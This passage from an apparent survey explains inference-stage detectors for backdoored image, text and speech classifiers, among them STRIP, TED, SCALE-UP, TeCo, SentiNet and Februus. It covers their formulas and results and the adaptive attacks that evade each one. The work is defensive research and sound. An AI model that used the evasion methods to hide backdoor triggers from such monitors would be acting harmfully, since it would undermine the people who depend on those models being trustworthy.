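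Against an attack with sample-specific triggers, Beatrix caught 99.8% of triggered traffic signs and 99.0% of triggered CIFAR-10 images. The live version of SCAn caught 83.3% and 28.6%, respectively. On CIFAR-10, 95.4% of Beatrix's alarms were correct, but half of the test images carried triggers. That works out to a false positive rate of just under 5%, so on a live feed, where triggers are rare, nearly all alarms would be false. Beatrix was weaker on text and speech. With the false positive rate set at 5%, it caught 90% and 75% of triggered inputs in two text attacks and 78% in one speech attack.

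Ma and colleagues tested the detector against an adaptive attack that targeted its assumption that triggered images have unusual correlations. On CIFAR-10, detection at a 1% false positive rate fell from 87% under the weakest version of the attack to 52% under a moderate one, while clean accuracy fell only from 92.7% to 89.8%. On traffic signs, detection was still 94% under the moderate version. The paper describes the detection rate as falling only slightly until the attack ruins the network, but the drop on CIFAR-10 was larger than this description suggests.

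Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) later tested Beatrix against an attack that combined source-specific and sample-specific triggers, in *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics*. Beatrix still caught between 82.5% and 100% of the images that activated the backdoor, and it flagged only about 4% of images without a trigger. Its weakness was with images that carried a trigger but came from a class on which the trigger had no effect. It flagged 47% of these on CIFAR-10 and 63% on traffic signs.

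Mo and colleagues count these as false positives, though a defender might only partly agree. Blocking a yield sign with an ineffective sticker does harm, because the network labels the sign correctly, but the alarm shows the defender that somebody is putting triggers on signs.

### TED and the path through the network

Mo and colleagues propose topological evolution dynamics (TED), a detector that follows an input's nearest neighbours from layer to layer. The defender stores the features of some clean images from every class. For a new image, TED sorts the stored images at each layer by their distance from it and records the rank of the closest one from the predicted class.

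A real speed-limit sign should have another speed-limit sign among its closest neighbours in every layer, so the rank of the nearest one might go 3, 2, 1, 1 from the first layer to the last. In the early layers, the closest neighbours of a stop sign with a trigger sticker are still other stop signs, and the nearest speed-limit sign may be 60th. The trigger moves the image close to speed-limit signs only near the end, so its sequence might be 60, 45, 20, 1. An outlier detector trained on the sequences of clean images should flag the second sequence as unusual. TED uses ranks because distances are not comparable between layers with different numbers of features.

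Mo and colleagues reported that TED caught every image that activated the backdoor in their combined attack, on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. It flagged at most 5.5% of images without triggers and 4% of those with ineffective triggers. The comparison with older detectors favours TED, because TED's designers devised the attack partly to defeat those detectors. On the sample-specific attack that Beatrix was designed to detect, TED caught 91.6% of triggered CIFAR-10 images and Beatrix caught 99.0%, though a larger share of TED's alarms were correct. In a test on toxic Twitter messages, TED caught 92% to 95% of triggered messages but flagged about a fifth of the clean ones.

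TED also kept a 100% detection rate against three of the four adaptive attacks that Mo and colleagues tried on handwritten digits. The fourth cut the rate to 50%, but only by lowering the network's accuracy on the target class to 50% as well. However, *TED-LaST* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks can get past TED by distorting the neighbourhood relations it relies on, and proposes a more robust version. *TED++* (2025), another successor, keeps the layer-by-layer screening. Comparing several layers therefore made evasion harder, but still possible.

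### A bound on false alarms

Each of these detectors needs a threshold, and a percentile taken from a limited number of clean inputs is only an estimate. *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule that accounts for this estimation error and works with almost any score.

This approach treats detection as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the new input comes from the same distribution as clean data. The alternative is only that it doesn't, because the defender doesn't know what triggered inputs look like. As a result, the framework can limit false alarms but can't guarantee that it will catch any particular share of attacks.

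The defender chooses a ceiling $\alpha$ for the false positive rate and a small probability $\delta$ that the promise fails. With $n$ clean inputs, the rule sets the threshold so that the share of clean scores below it is

$$1 - \alpha + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The margin $\varepsilon$ allows for the possibility that the clean sample is unrepresentative. If $\alpha$ is larger than $\varepsilon$, the actual false positive rate is at most $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

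Xian and colleagues normally use 1,000 clean inputs. With $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is about 4.3%, so the defender must set the threshold above 99.3% of the clean scores to guarantee a false positive rate of at most 5%. The true rate would then probably be well under 5%, but only the 5% limit is guaranteed. With 1,000 inputs, the theorem can't guarantee any rate below 4.3%, and guaranteeing 1% would require more than 18,000 inputs.

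The proof assumes that live clean inputs and the reference inputs are independent draws from one distribution, and that their scores are too. The second condition may fail because the proposed detector estimates normal features from the same inputs it uses to set the threshold, so those inputs may look more normal than new ones. Xian and colleagues address this by tuning the detector until a statistical test finds no difference between the scores of inputs used for the estimate and those held back. This is reasonable evidence for the condition but doesn't prove it. In their experiments, the measured false positive rates agreed with the bound.

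Their own score is a squared Mahalanobis distance in the last layer before classification. It departs from the usual scheme by measuring every input against one average for all clean data, instead of an average for its predicted class. It also has to cope with a shortage of data. ResNet-18, their main image network, has 512 features in this layer, so the covariance matrix has over 131,000 distinct entries to estimate from 1,000 inputs. Inverting it magnifies the errors. They therefore replace the estimated matrix $S$ with

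$$M = (1-\beta)S + \beta\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(S)}{d}\,I ,$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $\operatorname{tr}(S)/d$ is their average variance and $I$ is the identity matrix. In the two-feature example, $\beta = 0.5$ reduces the covariance from 0.8 to 0.4. The squared distances of the two points change from 1.1 and 10 to 1.4 and 3.3, so the detector gives up some contrast in return for stability.

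Xian and colleagues also derive an optimal score for a much simpler case, with normally distributed data, a linear classifier and a trigger that adds a fixed vector to the input. The proof of optimality doesn't apply to the practical score, which, unlike the optimal one, doesn't use the trigger.

They tested the practical score on 14 attacks and measured it by AUROC, the probability that a random triggered input scores higher than a random clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Ten of the attacks were on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs:

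| Attack | Kind | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Patch | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| TrojanNN | Optimised pattern | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Blended | Blended pattern | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| SIG | Clean-label | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| WaNet | Warp | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Dynamic | Sample-specific | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| SSBA | Sample-specific, invisible | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| TaCT | Source-specific | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Adaptive Patch | Suppresses feature separation | 0.98 | 0.87 |
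| Adaptive Blend | Suppresses feature separation | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Qi and colleagues used the last two attacks to defeat the training-stage detectors. On traffic signs, the best of those detectors, SPECTRE, scored 0.70 and 0.62 against these two attacks. A trusted clean reference set may explain part of the improvement, since SPECTRE has to estimate what is normal from a mixture of clean and poisoned examples.

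The weakest result is for the source-specific attack on traffic signs, perhaps partly because the method uses a single average for all 43 classes. If a triggered stop sign's features fall among those of other signs, they could be unusual for the predicted class without being far from that average. The choice of layer may also matter, given what Jebreel and colleagues found, and Xian and colleagues suggest looking beyond the last layer.

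Two further attacks, aimed at detectors of this type, lowered the score to 0.86 and 0.82 on traffic signs. The remaining two attacks were on text. On short film reviews, the method beat STRIP against both, but two simpler feature-based scores did better than the method against one of them. All these figures average over every possible threshold, so a defender can't work out from even a high figure how many attacks the detector will catch at a tolerable rate of false alarms.

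### What the defender has to supply

All four detectors read the network's hidden layers for every input they check, so they don't work for a buyer who can't access those layers, such as the developer whom Popovic and colleagues describe. The newer *TED++* still assumes complete access to the model. A company that runs a model as an online service could check inputs for its customers, but they would then depend on the company to report a backdoor in its own product.

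The detectors also need clean reference data, in amounts that differ widely.

| Detector | What it compares | Clean inputs in the main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise analysis | Direction of features in three selected layers | 1,000 for CIFAR-10, 1,263 for traffic signs |
| Beatrix | Correlations between feature maps | 30 per class |
| TED | Rank of the nearest neighbour at each layer | 1,000 in all; 200 per class for harder image sets |
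| Shrunken Mahalanobis score | Distance from the average of all clean data | 1,000 in all |

TED used 200 clean images per class, which came to 16,600 for its test on 83 people's faces and 20,000 for its test on 100 kinds of object. It may not need clean images from every class, though. In one experiment, Mo and colleagues built the detector from ten classes of object and tested it on ten others. It caught 93.5% of triggered images and wrongly flagged 3.5% of clean ones.

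The reference images also have to resemble the live images. In these experiments the clean reference and test images generally came from the same collection, but images from a car's camera may differ from the reference set. If the reference photographs all show signs in daylight, a stop sign in snow may lie far from every clean example, and the detector may flag it even though it has no trigger. Xian and colleagues' guarantee then no longer applies, because its first condition isn't met. The defender can add recent road photographs to the reference set, but has to be confident that almost all of them are free of triggers.

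## Perturbing the input and watching the answer

A buyer without access to a sign classifier's hidden layers can still use a perturbation detector, which needs only the model's outputs for altered copies of a picture. If a defender blends a photograph of a yield sign into one of an ordinary stop sign, the result is ambiguous, and the model's confidence will probably be split between classes. If the stop sign carries the yellow square, a backdoored model may still output "speed limit" with near certainty, because the square remains visible and outweighs everything else in the picture.

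An attacker wants a trigger that works on any sign, in any light and from any angle. A trigger that reliable also tends to keep the model's answer the same when a defender changes the rest of the picture, which makes the trigger easier to detect.

### STRIP

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, built the detector that later papers commonly use as a baseline. The name is short for "strong intentional perturbation". STRIP handles each incoming picture in five steps:

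1. Make $N$ copies of the picture.
2. Overlay each copy with a different clean image, drawn at random from a set the defender trusts.
3. Run the $N$ blends through the model and collect the probabilities it gives to each class.
4. Calculate the entropy of each prediction and average the $N$ results.
5. Flag the picture if the average falls below a threshold.

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is, in bits. If the model gives class $i$ the probability $y_{n,i}$ for blend $n$, and there are $M$ classes, the score is

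$$H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H_n, \qquad H_n = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i} .$$

For one blend of a clean stop sign, the model might give 0.5 to "stop", 0.25 to "yield" and 0.25 to "no entry". The entropy is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 2 = 1.5$ bits. For a blend of the sign with the sticker, it might give 0.99 to "speed limit" and 0.01 to "stop", for an entropy of about 0.08 bits. If the other blends give similar values, any threshold between 0.08 and 1.5 bits separates the two pictures.

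The formula calculates the entropy of each prediction separately, without comparing the predictions. If the model gave 0.99 to "yield" for one blend and 0.99 to "stop" for the next, each prediction would have an entropy of about 0.08, and STRIP would count both as signs of a trigger even though the answers differ. The method therefore relies on overlays making the model unsure about clean pictures.

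To set the threshold, the defender runs the procedure on clean pictures, fits a normal distribution to their scores and picks the percentile that matches the desired false positive rate. For traffic signs, the average clean score was 0.53 bits, and a false positive rate of 1% gave a threshold of 0.081. The normal distribution is unreliable for very rare scores, though. In one test on handwritten digits, a target false positive rate of 0.05% produced a negative threshold, which would never trigger an alarm because entropy is never negative.

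Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, with 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered pictures in each test and $N = 100$. At a false positive rate of 1%, it missed 1.85% of the digits with a small square trigger and none of the triggered pictures in the other four tests. (They write that misses stayed below 1% at this setting, but their figure for the square contradicts this.) STRIP doesn't look for the trigger's location, so it also worked well on large triggers, with no errors on a semi-transparent cartoon that covered the whole picture. Conditions were favourable in all these tests, which used small networks and fixed triggers that worked almost every time.

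Fewer overlays can be enough. On traffic signs, about ten completely separated clean pictures from triggered ones. A defender can choose the number of overlays, $N$, without seeing a trigger, by adding overlays until the spread of the clean scores stops changing much. With ten overlays, the check took 6.125 milliseconds on a Tesla K80 graphics processor, and an ordinary prediction took 4.63. Gao and colleagues describe this as 1.32 times the ordinary prediction time, but that figure covers only the check. Running the prediction and the check one after the other would take about 10.8 milliseconds, more than twice as long as the prediction alone. The ten extra predictions take much less than ten times as long as one because the processor handles them as a batch.

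Gao and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack designed to break the assumption that blends of a triggered picture give unusually confident answers. The scores of clean and triggered pictures became similar, and the attack still succeeded 99.95% of the time. But the clean scores also rose above 3.0 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes. They suggest treating such high scores as evidence that someone has tampered with the model. The defender still couldn't use the scores to tell which pictures carry the trigger.

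### Other ways to alter an input

STRIP's overlays have no direct equivalent for text, because sentences can't be averaged as images can. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019) adapts the method to text and sound under the name STRIP-ViTA. For text, STRIP-ViTA replaces 70% of the words in each copy with distinctive words from another text. For sound, it adds a second recording to the first.

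Replacing words can remove the trigger. A single trigger word remains in only about 30% of copies, while at least one word of a ten-word scattered trigger remains in about 97%. The main tests used triggers of seven and ten words. Detection generally improved with longer triggers. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the higher success rate of those attacks, but the greater chance that part of the trigger remains may also have helped.

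Errors were more common with text and speech than with pictures. At a false positive rate of 3%, STRIP-ViTA missed 2.05% of triggered film reviews and 3.5% of triggered consumer complaints. At a rate of 1%, it missed 7.1% and 19.6%. The film reviews had only two classes, positive and negative, so words from a random review often supported the class the model had already chosen. STRIP-ViTA therefore took replacement words only from reviews of the opposite class, which cut the misses at a 3% false positive rate from 10.3% to 2.05%. At the same rate, it missed between 3.55% and 5.45% of triggered spoken commands, depending on the network.

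With 20 altered copies, the text version took 49 milliseconds for a film review, compared with 12 for an ordinary prediction, and 118 milliseconds for a complaint, compared with 84. The sound version used ten copies and took 2.6 milliseconds, compared with 1.6 for an ordinary prediction.

STRIP and STRIP-ViTA both need class probabilities, which some online services withhold. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, describe a detector that needs only the predicted label. It multiplies every pixel value by several factors, for example 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and caps the results at the maximum brightness. The score is the share of brightened copies that keep the original label:

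$$\mathrm{SPC}(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n \in S}\mathbb{1}\{C(n \cdot x) = C(x)\} .$$

Here $S$ is the set of factors, $C$ gives the model's label, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the labels match and 0 otherwise. High scores are suspicious. A picture that stays "speed limit" at all five factors scores 1, and one that keeps its label only at the lowest factor scores 0.2.

The yellow square shows why this can work. If colour values run from 0 to 1, pure yellow is $(1, 1, 0)$, and multiplying it by a factor above 1 and capping the result at 1 leaves it unchanged. A red pixel at $(0.7, 0.1, 0.1)$ becomes white at a factor of 11, so the stop sign fades while the sticker stays the same. SCALE-UP also includes a theorem predicting stable answers for triggered pictures, but the theorem replaces the network with a much simpler model and assumes nearly as many poisoned training examples as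 clean ones. The evidence for the method is therefore mainly experimental. Clean pictures of some classes also keep their labels when brightened, but a defender with some clean examples of each class can correct for this.

*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents TeCo, which also needs only the model's predicted labels. TeCo applies 15 kinds of image corruption, such as random noise, at five levels of severity. For each kind, it raises the severity until the label changes and records that level, or 6 if the label never changes. The score is the standard deviation of these levels, and a high score suggests a trigger.

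With only four corruptions, a clean stop sign might change its label at levels 3, 3, 2 and 3, which gives a standard deviation of 0.4. A triggered one might change at levels 1, 6, 6 and 2, which gives 2.3, because its trigger withstands some corruptions and quickly fails under others. STRIP relies instead on the trigger surviving perturbation, so a trigger that survived all 15 corruptions at every level would be ideal for STRIP to detect but would score zero on TeCo and pass as clean.

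Liu and colleagues tested TeCo on seven attacks, five datasets and four network designs, and report an average AUROC of 0.94. TeCo needs no clean data to calculate its score, but a defender without clean data has to guess the threshold. With one fixed threshold throughout, it sorted only about 79% of pictures correctly on average. It also takes up to 75 extra predictions per picture, though it often did nearly as well with a lower maximum corruption severity.

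Some models don't give class labels at all. A vision encoder turns a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that other programs then use for tasks such as classification or captioning. Many developers download encoders that someone else has trained. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorIDS*, designed a detector that needs only such an encoder and the picture to check. It has four steps:

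1. Divide the picture into 256 patches and cover them one by one in random order, keeping the images from the first three quarters of the sequence.
2. Record the embedding of each image.
3. Measure how close together the first five embeddings lie, and multiply this distance by a fixed factor to get a radius.
4. Group the whole sequence with a density-based clustering method that uses this radius, and flag the picture if there is more than one group.

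The embedding of a clean picture should drift gradually as patches are masked. If the picture contains a trigger, the embedding should hardly move at first, because it depends little on the rest of the picture. Once the mask covers enough of the trigger, the embedding jumps. The small early movements produce a small radius, so the jump splits the sequence into two groups.

BackdoorIDS caught 83% to 97% of triggered pictures in five tests, including one on a captioning model and one on traffic signs. It also flagged 17% to 28% of clean pictures, far too many for most live uses. In one test, larger patches reduced the false positive rate from 26% to 7%, but detection fell from 96% to 86%. In the same setting, detection failed completely when JPEG quality was below 40 out of 100. The check took about 0.03 seconds for small pictures and 3.2 seconds for the captioning model, which itself needed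 9.9 seconds per picture.

| Detector | What it changes | What it reads | Clean data | Altered copies per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Overlays other images | Class probabilities | For overlays and threshold | 100 in the main tests, 10 for the timing |
| STRIP-ViTA | Replaces words or adds sound | Class probabilities | For replacements and threshold | 100 in the main tests, 10 or 20 for the timing |
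| SCALE-UP | Multiplies pixel values | Label | Optional | 5 with the factors above |
| TeCo | Applies 15 corruptions | Label | None | Up to 75 |
| BackdoorIDS | Covers patches | Embedding | None | About 190 |

Without clean data, the false positive rate depends on the default settings. Clean data is easier to find because only the images used to set the threshold have to resemble the live ones. The overlay images can come from a different dataset. In the STRIP-ViTA experiments, traffic sign overlays worked without error on a CIFAR-10 classifier, as did CIFAR-10 overlays on a traffic sign classifier.

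### Noise as a test of the model

Altering inputs doesn't always mean monitoring them. Erichson, Taylor and Mahoney (2020), in *Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware*, feed noisy images to a model to find out whether the model has a backdoor. They add random noise of increasing strength $\sigma$ and record the share of images for which the model gives some class a probability above a cut-off $\gamma$:

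$$T_\sigma^\gamma = \frac{\text{number of noisy images with } \max_i y_i > \gamma}{\text{number of noisy images}} .$$

A backdoored model tends to assign noisy images to the target class with high confidence. One clean CIFAR-10 network classified only 0.6% of noisy images with a probability above 0.99, while backdoored versions did so for 89% to 99.9%. Pure noise worked about as well as noisy photographs, so the test needs no data. Each run took less than two seconds.

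That speed doesn't measure the delay in a live system, because the test never examines a live input. The evidence on accuracy is also limited. Each of the five combinations of network and dataset had only one clean model for comparison, which is too few to estimate how often the test would flag a clean model as backdoored. Erichson and colleagues also chose the noise strength, which ranged from 4 to 100, by looking at where clean and backdoored models differed, and a buyer with a single suspect model can't make that comparison.

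A more formal test of this kind, from 2023, comes from Xiang, Xiong and Li, in *CBD*. The defender takes a clean picture from each class, adds noise to it many times and records how the model's answers divide among the classes. Averaging these shares over the pictures shows whether one class takes more than its fair portion. The defender compares the largest average share with results from a few clean models of the same design, trained for the purpose on a small set of clean data. (Other detectors add noise to a model's neurons instead of its inputs.)

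Xiang and colleagues prove that the test will detect a backdoor if

$$\Delta < \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-c) - \Phi^{-1}(1-\pi)\right) .$$

$\Delta$ is the largest change the trigger makes to any of the pictures, $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $c$ is the alarm threshold. $\pi$ measures how well the trigger withstands noise. It is the lowest probability, across the pictures, that a picture with the trigger and noise added is still assigned to the target class. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution.

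With a threshold of 0.4, the guarantee covers triggers up to about $1.5\sigma$ in size when $\pi = 0.9$, and up to about $2.6\sigma$ when $\pi = 0.99$. It therefore applies to small triggers that still work when noise is added. For small random patterns on traffic signs, the test found every backdoored model without a false alarm, and the guarantee covered 98% of them. On Tiny ImageNet, which has more varied pictures, the test found 72% of the backdoored models and the guarantee covered 40%.

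### When the trigger does not dominate

STRIP and SCALE-UP assume that the trigger still dominates the model's answer after the input is altered. TeCo and BackdoorIDS assume that it dominates at first but stops doing so under some corruptions (TeCo) or after enough masking (BackdoorIDS). Different attacks violate different parts of these assumptions.

A source-specific trigger, which works only on inputs from certain classes, may not dominate the model's answer. If a sticker works only on stop signs, overlaying a yield sign can hide the features the trigger depends on, and the answer becomes uncertain, much as it would for a clean picture. Tang and colleagues found that a model with such a backdoor responds to the sign's own features as well as the trigger, and that STRIP failed against their source-specific attack on traffic signs. They note that STRIP's chance of detecting such an attack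 depends on the number of classes, because it draws its overlays from all of them. With 43 kinds of sign, few overlays would show the one kind on which the trigger works.

Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged this weakness in 2019. In their test, the trigger worked on seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Clean and triggered pictures still had different score distributions, but the team concluded that a defender would need known triggered examples to use the difference.

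Results are more mixed for sample-specific triggers. These are often faint patterns spread over the picture, which an overlay can disrupt. When Guo and colleagues tested STRIP on CIFAR-10 for comparison with SCALE-UP, its AUROC was 0.99 for a patch, but only 0.50 (the same as guessing) for a sample-specific trigger and 0.48 for a warp.

STRIP's performance also depends on the network. Liu and colleagues tested it against another sample-specific attack on photographs from 200 classes. The AUROC was 0.42 with a convolutional network and 0.94 with a transformer, a design that processes an image as a set of patches. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell as low as 0.28 against the same attack. A value so far below 0.5 means that triggered pictures usually had higher entropy than clean ones, the opposite of the pattern STRIP relies on. STRIP can therefore sometimes detect sample-specific triggers, but a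 defender can't know in advance whether it will work on a particular network.

Triggers that work unreliably are also harder to detect, though missing them does less harm. STRIP-ViTA made no errors on image classifiers whose triggers always worked, but on a publicly available traffic-sign model with an attack success rate of 97.4%, it missed 7.3% of triggered images at a false positive rate of 3%. When Huang and colleagues examined the triggered traffic signs that BackdoorIDS had missed, the trigger worked on only 49% of them, compared with 90% of those the detector caught. Counting every missed image as a successful attack would therefore exaggerate the danger.

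An adaptive attacker can deliberately make a trigger fragile. One such attack targeted SCALE-UP's assumption that a triggered image keeps the same answer when brightened, and it reduced the detector's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.97 to 0.47. But the trigger no longer worked reliably when Guo and colleagues added a little random noise, so a defender could disable it without detecting it.

Attackers don't always have to give up so much attack success or clean accuracy to evade detection. Liu and colleagues tried adaptive attacks on TeCo's assumption that triggered pictures respond unevenly to corruption. Against one sample-specific attack on CIFAR-10, TeCo's AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.59. The attack still succeeded 92% of the time, and clean accuracy dropped only from 92.7% to 89.8%. The same approach weakened TeCo much less on traffic signs and CIFAR-100, where the AUROC stayed at about 0.91.

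Semantic backdoors are a harder case because they may have no separate trigger. An ordinary kind of picture activates the backdoor, such as a green car or a car with racing stripes. If the car itself is the trigger, a defender can't change the rest of the picture while leaving the trigger alone. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) report in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* that detectors designed for trigger patterns, including SCALE-UP, do not work well on such models. They left STRIP out of the comparison because it relies on much the same observation as SCALE-UP.

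## Cutting out the suspicious region and restoring the image

BackdoorIDS can detect that part of a picture controls the answer, but it doesn't locate it. A segmentation detector looks for that part, such as the yellow square on the stop sign, and then either tests it on other pictures or removes it before classifying the sign.

### SentiNet

Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, built a detector that tests the region. It starts with a saliency map, which scores each part of a picture by how much it contributed to the model's answer. SentiNet makes its maps with Grad-CAM, a method that uses the feature maps of a late layer. For class $c$, feature map $A^k$ gets the weight

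$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},$$

where $y^c$ is the model's score for the class before it converts scores to probabilities, and $Z$ is the number of positions in the map. The weight measures how much the score rises, on average, when the values in that feature map rise. The saliency map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

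$$L^c = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

Suppose one feature map responds to yellow squares and has the value 4 at the sticker, and another responds to octagonal edges and has the value 3 along the rim of the sign. For the class "speed limit", their weights might be 0.5 and −0.2. The saliency is then $0.5 \times 4 = 2$ at the sticker and $-0.2 \times 3 = -0.6$ along the rim. The negative value becomes zero, so only the sticker shows up.

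SentiNet checks a picture in six steps:

1. Classify the picture, make a saliency map for the predicted class and keep the region where the map exceeds 15% of its maximum.
2. Split the picture into segments, classify each one and note the two most confident classes other than the predicted one.
3. Make saliency maps for those two classes and subtract their regions from the original region, which gives some smaller candidates.
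4. Paste each candidate region onto clean pictures (100 in the main tests) and count how many the model now assigns to the predicted class.
5. Paste random noise of the same shape onto the same pictures and record the model's average confidence.
6. Compare both numbers with the usual values for clean pictures, and flag the input if it lies too far outside their range.

The subtraction matters because a saliency map for a triggered face can cover the face as well as the trigger. The noise test helps distinguish a trigger from a large piece of a real object. If the cut-out is most of a real speed-limit sign, pasting it over a yield sign will make the model answer "speed limit" even without a backdoor. Noise of the same size would also hide the yield sign, so the model's confidence would drop. A small trigger sticker changes most of the answers, while noise of the same size leaves the model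 confident.

Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on three models:

| Model | Attack | Is the model backdoored? | Successful attacks caught | Clean pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | Small square trigger | Yes | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Road signs | Yellow flower | Yes | 85.0% | 13.1% |
| Everyday objects | One adversarial patch | No | 98.5% | 4.8% |
| Everyday objects | Two adversarial patches | No | 99.2% | 4.8% |
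| Everyday objects | Printed adversarial patch, filmed | No | 93.7% | 9.8% |

Only the face and road-sign results concern backdoors. An adversarial patch is a pattern that an attacker optimises to fool a model nobody has tampered with.

The detection rates count only pictures in which the trigger changed the model's answer, so they don't give the share of all triggered pictures that SentiNet would detect. The trigger worked on 368 of 400 faces, and SentiNet caught 365 of those. It worked on 134 of 145 road signs, and SentiNet caught 114. SentiNet also flagged 19 clean road signs, which the paper's text calls false negatives but which are false positives. At that rate, about one ordinary sign in eight would raise an alarm.

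Chou and colleagues' average detection rate of 96.22% is a poor guide to performance on backdoors because two of the five results it averages come from the same face model with different noise patterns, and two come from adversarial patches. Counting each backdoored model once gives about 92%. They attribute the weaker road-sign result to a coarser saliency map, on a 12 × 12 grid instead of 16 × 16. With a coarser map, the method cuts out pieces of the stop sign along with the flower, and those pieces interfere with the test.

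SentiNet is slow, taking about 4.9 seconds in total when its measured steps are added up. Segmentation took 2 seconds. The other steps ran on a Tesla K80 graphics processor, where computing the saliency map took 0.4 seconds and classifying the pasted pictures took about 2.5 seconds. Chou and colleagues published a total of 2.5 seconds because they expected a more efficient implementation to cut the classification time to 0.1 seconds. Even at that speed, they thought the method might be impractical for self-driving cars.

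The method assumes that whatever controls the model's answer stands out in the saliency map. In adaptive attacks on this assumption, at most about 10% of attempts both fooled the model and stayed hidden from the map. But these attacks used adversarial patches against a clean model. An attacker who trains the model can also influence its saliency maps, so this test doesn't show whether the assumption holds for backdoors.

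### Februus

*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) repairs every incoming picture without first testing it for a trigger, because a car that detects a trigger sticker still has to decide whether to stop. It makes a saliency map with Grad-CAM, replaces the most salient region with a grey box, fills in the box and sends the result to the classifier.

A generative adversarial network, a pair of competing programs, fills the removed region. A generator produces content for the gap and a discriminator classifies pictures as filled or real, which pushes the generator towards more convincing results. Februus uses two discriminators, one for the whole picture and one for the filled patch. The defender trains them on clean pictures with boxes of random size and position, so doesn't need to know the trigger. Without the filling, removing the region can reduce accuracy by as much as 10%.

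The training pictures don't need labels, but Doan and colleagues used many, from 4,591 Belgian traffic signs to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. The defender also needs some labelled pictures to decide how much to remove. Doan and colleagues removed as much as they could without lowering accuracy on these pictures by 2% or more.

They tested Februus with a flower, a Post-it note, flag badges and a facial tattoo as triggers:

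| Task | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.25% | 90.8% | 90.2% |
| German traffic signs | 100% | 0.00% | 96.8% | 95.1% |
| Belgian traffic signs | 100% | 0.12% | 97.0% | 95.6% |
| Faces | 100% | 0.00% | 91.9% | 91.8% |

After Februus repaired pictures of German traffic signs, the classifier was slightly more accurate on those that had contained a trigger (96.6%) than on those that had been clean. This is probably because the most salient part of a clean picture is the sign itself, so Februus removes useful information.

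Februus also worked against triggers split into several pieces, reducing attack success from 100% to 0.32%. Large triggers impaired restoration more than removal. When a Post-it note covered a quarter of a German traffic sign, only 1.9% of attacks succeeded, but accuracy fell to 80.6%.

Februus was less effective against a source-specific trigger, which worked on 50 of the 170 people in the face data. It cut attack success from 98% to 15%, and removing more of each picture would have lowered accuracy. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that a source-specific backdoor responds to the object as well as the trigger, so the saliency map probably spreads over both.

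Doan and colleagues also considered an attacker who trains the model to keep its trigger out of the saliency map. Mild versions of the attack had little effect on Februus. Stronger versions reduced both the model's accuracy and the attack's success. They also lowered the model's average confidence to below 20%, which a buyer could notice.

Februus took 6 to 8 milliseconds per picture on three of the tasks and 30 on the faces, using an RTX 2080 graphics card. Doan and colleagues claim that it is around 800 times faster than SentiNet, but they give SentiNet's time as 23.3 seconds, about nine times the 2.5 seconds that SentiNet's designers published. At 2.5 seconds, the ratio is closer to 80.

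Researchers who developed BDMAE, a competing method, later tested Februus and got less favourable results. They found that Grad-CAM did not work well on deeper networks, so they substituted two newer kinds of saliency map. On German traffic signs, attacks still succeeded an average of 38% of the time with one map and 15% with the other. On faces, Februus lowered clean accuracy from 95.5% to about 65%. These tests gave Februus an advantage, since the researchers chose its removal threshold for each attack after seeing the results. On the small CIFAR-10 network that Doan and colleagues had used, Februus still kept attack success below 3%. Its reliability therefore depends heavily on whether the saliency map suits the network.

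### Finding the region without gradients or clean data

SentiNet and Februus find the suspicious region with Grad-CAM, which needs the model's gradients and feature maps, so a buyer who cannot access the internals of a sign reader cannot use them. A defender can instead find the region by covering different parts of the image and observing how the output changes, as BackdoorIDS does.

BDMAE needs only the model's label. It relies on a masked autoencoder, a network that has learned to fill in missing parts of pictures. Its designers used one that others had already trained on a large photograph collection. The procedure has four steps:

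1. Divide the picture into 196 patches, cover three quarters of them at random and let the autoencoder fill them in. Do this 25 times.
2. Give each patch two scores, one for how much the restored patch differs from the original and one for how often covering the patch changes the label.
3. Refine the scores over ten rounds by covering groups of neighbouring patches. If the label changes, raise the scores of the covered patches and lower the others; if it doesn't, do the reverse.
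4. Restore the highest-scoring patches, combine the results for several thresholds and classify the repaired picture.

The two scores make up for each other's weaknesses. A yellow square looks out of place, so the autoencoder is unlikely to redraw it, and the first score rises. But the autoencoder also can't redraw many details of a face, and the second score, which is based on labels, helps separate these from the trigger. A single-pixel trigger is hard to find from appearance alone. A larger trigger often remains partly visible after random covering, which weakens the second score.

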